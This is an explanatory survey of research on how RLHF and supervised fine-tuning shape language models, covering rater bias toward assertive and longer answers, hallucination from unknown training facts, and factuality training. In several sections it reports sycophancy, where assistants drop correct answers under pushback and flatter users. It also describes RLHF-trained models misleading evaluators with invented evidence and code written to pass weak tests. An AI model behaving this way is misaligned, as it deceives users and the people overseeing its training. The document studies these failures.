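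The workers found factual errors in 4.3% of answers written without any instruction about style, and the researchers found them in 20.3%. For authoritative answers, the workers' figure fell to 2.2%, while the researchers' rose to 24.6%. For cautious answers, the workers' figure was 7.1% and the researchers' was 12.5%. The workers therefore ranked the styles in reverse order, finding the most errors in the cautious answers, which really had the fewest. These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. Cautious answers were also shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

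The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between workers and researchers is far larger. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), so a reward model trained on such scores would probably learn to reward assertiveness.

The evidence that this happens in practice is weaker. At the same quality score, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model that had learned from preference scores without reinforcement learning. Hosking and colleagues called the result preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways. Still, the Cohere model suggests that an answer can score well while sounding less assertive.

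### Longer answers win

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Long Way to Go* how much of the improvement from RLHF comes just from longer responses. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preference pairs: WebGPT (human judgments of long answers to questions), Stack (upvotes on technical questions) and RLCD (machine-made preferences about conversations).

To separate length from everything else, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bucket:

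$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r^{\,\text{PPO}}_b - \bar r^{\,\text{SFT}}_b\right)$$

NRG is the non-length reward gain, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\bar r_b$ is the average reward in bucket $b$. If PPO only made answers longer, the rewards within each bucket would stay the same and NRG would be zero.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

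$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is a target length. If $L$ is 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
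| Win rate over SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may be biased toward longer answers. But that bias can't fully explain the result, because always picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stopped the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead.

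The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models exaggerated this tendency. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, although the reward model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. It could learn little from most pairs, and the pairs that were easy for it were mainly those where the longer answer had won.

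No remedy for long answers worked on every dataset. Balancing the data so that long answers lost as often as they won worked very well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the same step left the reward model barely more accurate than guessing. A stronger KL penalty shortened the answers on WebGPT but also lowered their win rate.

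Another remedy, now used by some benchmarks, is to publish length-controlled win rates, which use a statistical model to estimate how often an answer would win if both answers were equally long. This makes rankings fairer, but it doesn't change a reward model that has already learned to favour length. It can also overcorrect, since some long answers are better because they contain more information.

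### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy was one suspected cause of the increased agreement with stereotypes that Li and colleagues measured after fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even while admitting to being unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, although they could name the right poet when asked.

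To find out whether raters reward this behaviour, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of Bai and colleagues' dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user. A regression on those features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. But the raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

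The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Across 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the plain corrections gave no explanation and the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. But for the hardest misconceptions, the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably for the hard misconceptions.

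Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. Biased praise and repetition of users' mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an older model, repetition of mistakes went down. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward model was not its only source.

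Newer evidence also points to an earlier stage. Yao and colleagues found in 2026 that base models rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every fine-tuned version they tested did, including those fine-tuned only with SFT. When the user named an alternative, most fine-tuned models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. However, researchers measure sycophancy in different ways. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five and notes that current research does not test whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

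The best-known case in a product came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, a few days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI reported sycophancy rates of 14.5% for GPT-4o and under 6% for GPT-5 on prompts written to provoke it.

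### Persuasive wrong answers

More seriously, RLHF may teach a model to convince people of falsehoods. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. For the stories, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

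After RLHF, the models were hardly more correct, but evaluators approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. They also accepted wrong answers more often. On the stories, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 65% with a reward model made for the task, and from 47% to 70% with a general one trained on users' votes. On the programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The story models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tend to write. Their training reward had depended only on the two easiest tests for each problem.

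Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious faults, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The model being trained received only the opening of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore still reward convincing answers but had almost no way to reward correct ones.

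They repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer base model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, the model did little better than guessing. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming models, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short.

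The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it is still a fair picture of what can happen when nobody in the training loop can check the answer. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

### When fluency and factuality conflict

Fluency and truth have largely separate sources. A model gets most of its fluency from pretraining, and the KL penalty helps preserve it, while training shifts the content towards whatever earns a higher reward. In an extreme example from OpenAI's GPT-2 project, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. The mistake also affected the KL penalty, so the text stayed natural. Overnight, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which labelers had been told to rate lowest.

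A fluent answer can also be true, but fluency and truth conflict when a rater can't check the claims in the time available and a false answer is easier to make attractive than a true one. This is most likely with specialist questions, long answers with many separate claims, and beliefs the user already holds. It is much less likely when the rater has the source at hand or a program can check the result. Some tasks, such as continuing a story, have no facts to get wrong. GPT-2 needed only 5,000 comparisons to learn to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style, and labelers preferred the results to the base model's at least 86% of the time.

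A reward model with better judgment helps even if the style of the answers stays the same. Sharma and colleagues made a reward model less sycophantic without retraining it, by starting each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers. This version selected more truthful answers than the original. A perfect judge of truth would have done much better still. On the hardest misconceptions, when the original reward model chose the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. When a perfect judge chose, the figure was about 25%. Training for factuality can also make answers plainer.

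### Why answers become more alike

Part of the loss of variety follows from the formula for the ideal tuned model in RLHF, which turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the reference model gives ten equally good answers a probability of 10% each, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher than the rest. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the weight of that answer grows by a factor of $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, and its probability becomes 20/(20 + 9), or 69%. With $\beta = 0.05$, it becomes 98%. If all ten had equal rewards, they would stay equally likely. But a learned reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so small and possibly meaningless differences can decide which answer the tuned model nearly always gives.

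Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how human feedback affected the variety of answers from 7-billion-parameter Llama models that summarised Reddit posts or followed instructions. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, then counted distinct word sequences, measured how similar the sentences were in meaning, and used another model to detect whether sentences contradicted or implied one another.

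Answers to the same prompt varied much less after RLHF than after SFT. On some measures, even answers to *different* prompts became more alike, so the model's writing partly converged on one style. However, RLHF models did better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts. The measures of variety also count differences that come from mistakes, so some of the drop may be due to fewer mistakes.

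SFT can narrow a model too. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) used a mathematics test to compare models given too little, moderate and excessive SFT. Token entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on one next token, was 0.184 after moderate SFT and 0.024 after excessive SFT. The excessively trained model did slightly better on a single attempt, with 15.8% correct against 15.2%. But with several attempts per problem, it found at least one right answer for 27.0% of problems, against 30.5% for the moderately trained model. A system that samples many answers and keeps the best would therefore do worse with the excessively trained model, though a person who wants one answer would hardly notice the difference.

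Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, but a model can be uncertain about its next word and still repeat the same ideas. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured variety in both next-token choices and ideas after each training stage, and found that SFT and reward-based training affect them differently. Variety of ideas matters to researchers who hope to replace human subjects with language models in surveys and experiments, because a simulated population should disagree about as much as a real one. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that training such as RLHF reduces this variety.

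Developers can also reward variety directly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a bonus for novelty to the usual reward. The resulting models' answers varied more in both wording and meaning than those of ordinary RLHF models, and GPT-4 gave them higher average scores on a general test of conversation. But they won only 22% to 33% of head-to-head comparisons and tied or lost the rest, so the evidence that quality also improved is modest.

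## Why can supervised fine-tuning make a model invent facts?

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model less accurate even when every example answer is true. A common conjecture is that the harm comes from examples that state facts the base model never learned. Training on these examples rewards the model for giving specific, confident answers that its knowledge doesn't support, and it may then answer other questions in the same way.

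Gao (2021) gave an early version of this argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Gao argued that imitating people spoils a model's calibration because the people may know more than the model does. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, repeated the argument in a 2023 talk. His example, as reported by the news site The Decoder, was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The right answer is *Solo*, but if the base model has never come across the film, learning to give that answer teaches it to make up a title. The people writing the example answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows.

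The conjecture covers two kinds of error. A model may invent an answer to a question it could never have answered, or it may fail a question it answered correctly before fine-tuning. Researchers call both hallucination, but they seem to have different causes.

### Grading facts by sampling

Testing the conjecture requires finding out what the base model already knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this by asking PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, each question many times. The questions covered simple facts from the database Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. The researchers asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For every prompt, the model answered once greedily, always taking the most probable token,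 and 16 times with some randomness. The researchers used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four grades.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Random answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
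| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

About a third of the facts were Unknown. The grades are estimates, partly because an answer had to match the reference exactly. Of 100 answers that didn't match, ten were paraphrases or were more or less specific than the reference. But after fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so it can't have known many of the answers already.

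Gekhman and colleagues chose not to use made-up facts, although these would certainly have been new to the model. A false birthplace for a real person might overwrite something the model had already learned. Invented people would leave out the more common case, where the model has some information about the person but lacks the detail.

### Unknown facts do harm once the model learns them

The researchers fine-tuned on 6,142 facts each time but varied the share that was Unknown. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining.

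The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference. After 50 epochs, the model could reproduce every training answer, and models trained on datasets with Unknown facts did worse than those trained on the same datasets without them.

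A linear formula fits this pattern well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Accuracy is in percent, $|D|$ is the number of training facts, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown facts the model has learned so far. "Known" includes the top three grades. If half the facts are Unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all the known facts and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned both. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, so the formula correctly predicts the size of the fall but is about two points too low throughout.

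In this fit, the two counts account for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$). This is a correlation, and many of the data points come from successive epochs of the same training run, so they aren't independent.

The harm also spread to seven kinds of question that were not in the training data, though the effect was smaller (coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0). For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned more generally to answer without knowledge. They tested only one model, but they point to a matching result from FLAME, a factuality method whose developers found that training on answers written with retrieved documents made a model less factual.

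### Why partly known facts help most

The same study trained separate models, each on facts of a single grade. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on all test questions, then on two grades of test question after 50 epochs.

| Training facts | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
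| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

Training only on Unknown facts gave 37.5% accuracy with early stopping and 25.8% at convergence. At convergence, the model got almost half of the questions wrong that the base model had always answered correctly.

Training on MaybeKnown facts gave the best results, ahead of HighlyKnown ones. The base model already answers HighlyKnown questions correctly with any of the prompts, so training on them teaches it little beyond the format. It can answer MaybeKnown questions with only some prompts, so training on those probably gives it practice in recall. The benefit carried over to other MaybeKnown facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on HighlyKnown ones. With an Unknown fact, the model has nothing to recall. Developers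 don't need a dataset of only MaybeKnown facts, though, since the natural mixture did about as well with early stopping.

Even training on facts a model partly knows causes some forgetting. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B only on MaybeKnown facts, then graded again how well the model knew each fact. About 31% of the WeaklyKnown facts and 3% of the Unknown ones had moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, although none of them were in the training data. But 21% of the HighlyKnown facts had moved down. Some of this movement is chance, because the grades depend on random samples. A second round of training added the facts that had become MaybeKnown and mixed in some HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting.

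### What a model answers when it does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied questions that the base model could not answer. They reasoned that a model struggles to learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. The result is a kind of "blind guess":

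$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P}\sum_{(x_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its target answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. $P$ is a distribution over answers that is the same for every question. In SFT, the loss is lowest when $P$ matches the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples.

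The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over all four letters, the model's guesses on unfamiliar test questions were too.

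Free-form answers to trivia questions followed the same pattern. A model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar, while one trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions said that instead. A model that invents a birthplace is therefore likely to name a plausible town, because the birthplaces in its training data were towns.

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to guess blindly, depending on the rewards. In one test, a right answer to a four-option question earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess earned 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so. Reward models can make blind guesses too. One whose training examples for unfamiliar questions were all correct answers tended to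 rate any answer to such a question as correct.

These experiments support the conjecture for questions that a model could never answer, but they don't explain why Gekhman and colleagues' model could no longer answer questions it had once answered correctly.

### Forgetting known facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss as forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts held out of training. In the first epoch or two, the model learned the question format and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out facts. As it then learned the Unknown facts, its accuracy on the held-out facts fell to 78%. When the researchers left the Unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed near 96%, so the drop came from learning new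 facts and not from fine-tuning on known ones.

Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended with accuracy 11 to 12 points lower when the training data included Unknown facts. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less well. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

Training only on HighlyKnown facts reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to 5%, perhaps because the model adapted to facts that were easy to recall. This may be one reason HighlyKnown facts were not the best training data in the 2024 study.

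### Freezing and self-distillation

One way to prevent forgetting is to keep the model from learning new facts. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward parts store many of the facts. Kaplan and colleagues froze one part and trained the other. The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, along with results for two methods that train throughout the model. LoRA, a common method, saves memory by training small added matrices instead of the original parameters.

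| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention parts preserved the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. It still learned to answer in the right format, so this method suits a developer who wants to change a model's format or tone. With the two larger models, training all of the attention parts wasn't restrictive enough, so the researchers had to train just one of the several matrices that make up attention.

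Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while protecting the old ones. The researchers first trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy as the "teacher". They then continued training on all the facts with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\,p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_\theta\,]\big]$$

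Here $p_{\text{teacher}}$ and $p_\theta$ are the next-token probabilities of the teacher and the model being trained, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the tokens of the training examples, and $\lambda$, set to 1, weights the second term. The formula omits a temperature setting that sharpens both distributions. The second term resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but it applies to the training examples rather than to answers the model writes itself.

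This reduced the fall on held-out facts from about 15 points to about 2. Methods that only limit how far the parameters move did much worse, ending between 80% and 83%. Restricting the second term to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary, but 76 random tokens gave no protection. So the training needs to preserve the relative probabilities the model gives to plausible answers.

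### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the forgetting. The first is cloned answering behaviour. SFT rewards an answer every time, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact. If so, any set of unknown facts should do similar damage. The second is limited capacity, where new facts displace old ones because the model has little room left. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. The third is interference. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so changing one representation can disturb similar ones. The damage should then depend on how closely the new names resemble old ones.

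To separate these explanations, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question asked about each place, the real countries used as answers and the training method stayed the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points with any number of new facts from a thousand to a million.

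The researchers also replaced one or two pieces of each realistic new place name with pieces of random identifiers. They measured the cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities. After fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts, forgetting was greater when this similarity was higher.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
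|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference. A simple shortage of capacity should have shown up with a million identifiers, and if cloning were the cause, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. But the experiment measured only the loss of facts the model once knew. Cloning is still the better explanation for Kang and colleagues' results, where the model never knew the answers. The tests also don't establish whether forgotten facts are gone or just harder to recall.

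### Bergadena and Milan

Suppose the model learns that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece. It already knows that Milan is in Italy. Kaplan and colleagues describe the model's memory as a table of associations between names and answers, where each name and each answer is a vector. In this simplified picture, one training step on Bergadena changes Milan's score for country $y$ by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_{\text{Greece}}-\bar u\rangle\cdot\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\,k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

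Here $k$ is the vector for a name, $u_y$ is the vector for the answer $y$, and $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current prediction for Bergadena. The learning rate is $\eta$, and the angle brackets are dot products. The first product sets how strongly the step pushes towards country $y$. The second measures the overlap between the two names' vectors and sets how much of that push also applies to Milan.

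Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Milan scores 5.0 for Italy and 4.2 for Greece, so Italy leads by 0.8. A training step shifts Bergadena's scores by 1.0 in favour of Greece over Italy. If the overlap is 0.7, Milan's scores also shift by 0.7 towards Greece, and Italy's lead shrinks to 0.1. After a second such step, the model outputs that Milan is in Greece. If the new place were an identifier with an overlap of 0.05, two such steps would shift Milan's scores by only 0.1, and Italy would still lead by 0.7.

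In real training, some of the invented cities are in Italy, and training on them pushes the other way, so much of the effect cancels out. The remaining effect grows with the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and all the new names. A correct answer with only a small lead over other answers is easier to overturn, which fits the heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts.

The measured similarities don't fit this formula well, though. With a similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers would give a sum of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places would give at most 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused less. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative, and their similarity score probably measures the relevant overlap too crudely.

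### Shared wording

The loss of accuracy also depends on how a question is worded. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They used extra pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people and left out the other 1,000. After they fine-tuned the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, its accuracy on the same tasks about known people fell by 25.6 points. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

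Shared wording alone can't be enough, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for the identifiers and the name-like places. The people Dang and colleagues invented all had ordinary-looking names, so similar wording and similar names probably both contributed.

The researchers also found that learning unknown facts made the model pay less attention to the person's name when answering. The model may then rely more on the rest of the question, which could explain why errors spread between questions that share wording. But accuracy didn't always fall with attention to names. When the researchers held the attention layers' outputs close to their earlier values, accuracy on real-world questions improved, even though attention to the names in those questions fell further.

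How unknown facts are distributed also matters. For example, when every university in the training data was unknown, even a small number of them did serious damage, but including some known universities reduced it. Training on known facts last also helped. When they made up 20% of the data and came last, accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, while shuffling the same data gave worse results.

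### Ordinary instruction data

All of these experiments used short questions with a single answer, but ordinary training answers are longer and mix facts with advice, explanation and style. So Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and tested it on 229 held-out facts that the base model knew well. Standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy that any of the training runs reached, self-distillation 1.7 points below, and attention-only training 0.9 points below. But compared with the base model, standard SFT lost only 2.6 points, or about six questions.

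The remedies do little harm to general answer quality. In comparisons scored by a judge model, the self-distilled model's answers were judged better than the reference answers 52% of the time, compared with 51% for standard SFT, 47% for attention-only training and 39% for the base model. Differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) changed the data instead of the training method. They split crowd-written answers into single claims and checked whether the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each one. They then made three versions of the dataset, in which the model could recall all, half or none of the factual claims. After fine-tuning, each model wrote biographies of 500 people.

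| Known claims in the training data | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| Half | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| None | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The model trained only on known claims was the most accurate, but it refused far more often and stated fewer true facts in total. All three datasets contained the same number of refusals, so the known claims must have affected when the model answered rather than refused. The dataset with half its claims unknown did about as much harm as the one with no known claims, whereas in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment the harm grew steadily with the share of unknown claims. Three datasets are too few to show how many unknown claims a dataset can contain before accuracy drops.

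## How can a model be trained to make fewer false claims?

Developers can score a model's answers for accuracy and train it towards the higher-scoring ones. In the experiments below, this cut the number of false claims per answer by a fifth to more than half. Scoring is difficult because a biography may contain dozens of claims to check, and because a model can raise its share of true claims by making fewer claims or by adding true ones that nobody asked for.

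### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Min and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the method that most of this work builds on. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. A second model checks every claim against a reference, usually Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that the reference supports:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

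Here $y$ is the answer, $A_y$ the set of its claims, $|A_y|$ their number and $C$ the reference. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the reference supports claim $a$ and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't lower the score.

Another way to score a claim is to test how consistently the model answers a question about it. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) turned each claim into a question, asked a base model the question 20 times and grouped the answers that meant the same. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group. This method needs no reference text, but it relies on the model answering more consistently about facts it has learned.

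The table shows both methods applied to a short biography that describes the musician Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist born in Paris in 1951. The biography is adapted from an example by Tian and colleagues, and the numbers of matching answers are made up.

| Claim | Reference | Score | Most common answer in 20 tries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1951 | Born in 1955 | 0 | 1955 (9 times) | 0.45 |
| Born in Paris | Born in Paris | 1 | Paris (18 times) | 0.90 |
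| Plays the flute | Plays the cello | 0 | Cello (20 times) | 1.00 |
| **Whole biography** | | **0.33** | | **0.78** |

The flute claim is false but scores 1, because the method measures how consistently the model answers the question, without comparing the most common answer with the claim. A misconception that the model always repeats would also score 1.

Automatic scoring makes training affordable. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. Min and colleagues built an automatic scorer that estimated FActScore to within 2% of the human results. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored only 58% on biographies by this measure.

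*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists the score's simplifying assumptions: whether the reference supports a claim is beyond dispute, every claim is equally important, and the reference doesn't contradict itself. A wrong birth year therefore lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. The score also ignores omissions. If the biography above said only that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris, its reference-based score would rise from 33% to 100%.

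### Automatic preference pairs

Tian and colleagues used these scores to make preference pairs without human labelers. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people, paired every two biographies of the same person and marked the higher-scoring one as better. This gave up to 45 pairs per person, or 13,320 in total. They did the same with questions about 150 medical conditions, then used DPO to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Llama-2 on people and conditions held out of training.

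| Llama-2 version | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Correct, biographies | Correct, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version, with RLHF | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| DPO, pairs scored by reference | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 78.3% |
| DPO, pairs scored by consistency | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 70.4% |

With reference-based scores, the model made fewer false claims and more true ones than after SFT, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims overall. With consistency scores, it made slightly fewer true claims. The consistency method was also less dependable on Llama-1, an older model, where it slightly increased the number of false medical claims. Reference-based training also helped the chat version, which had already been through RLHF, raising its share of correct claims in biographies from 74.8% to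 83.1%.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to choose the training pairs and to measure the results, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. They therefore asked people to check answers from the Llama-1 models against Wikipedia. Accuracy in these checks rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. FActScore gave the biographies a higher accuracy after training, 92.1%, but most of the improvement was real.

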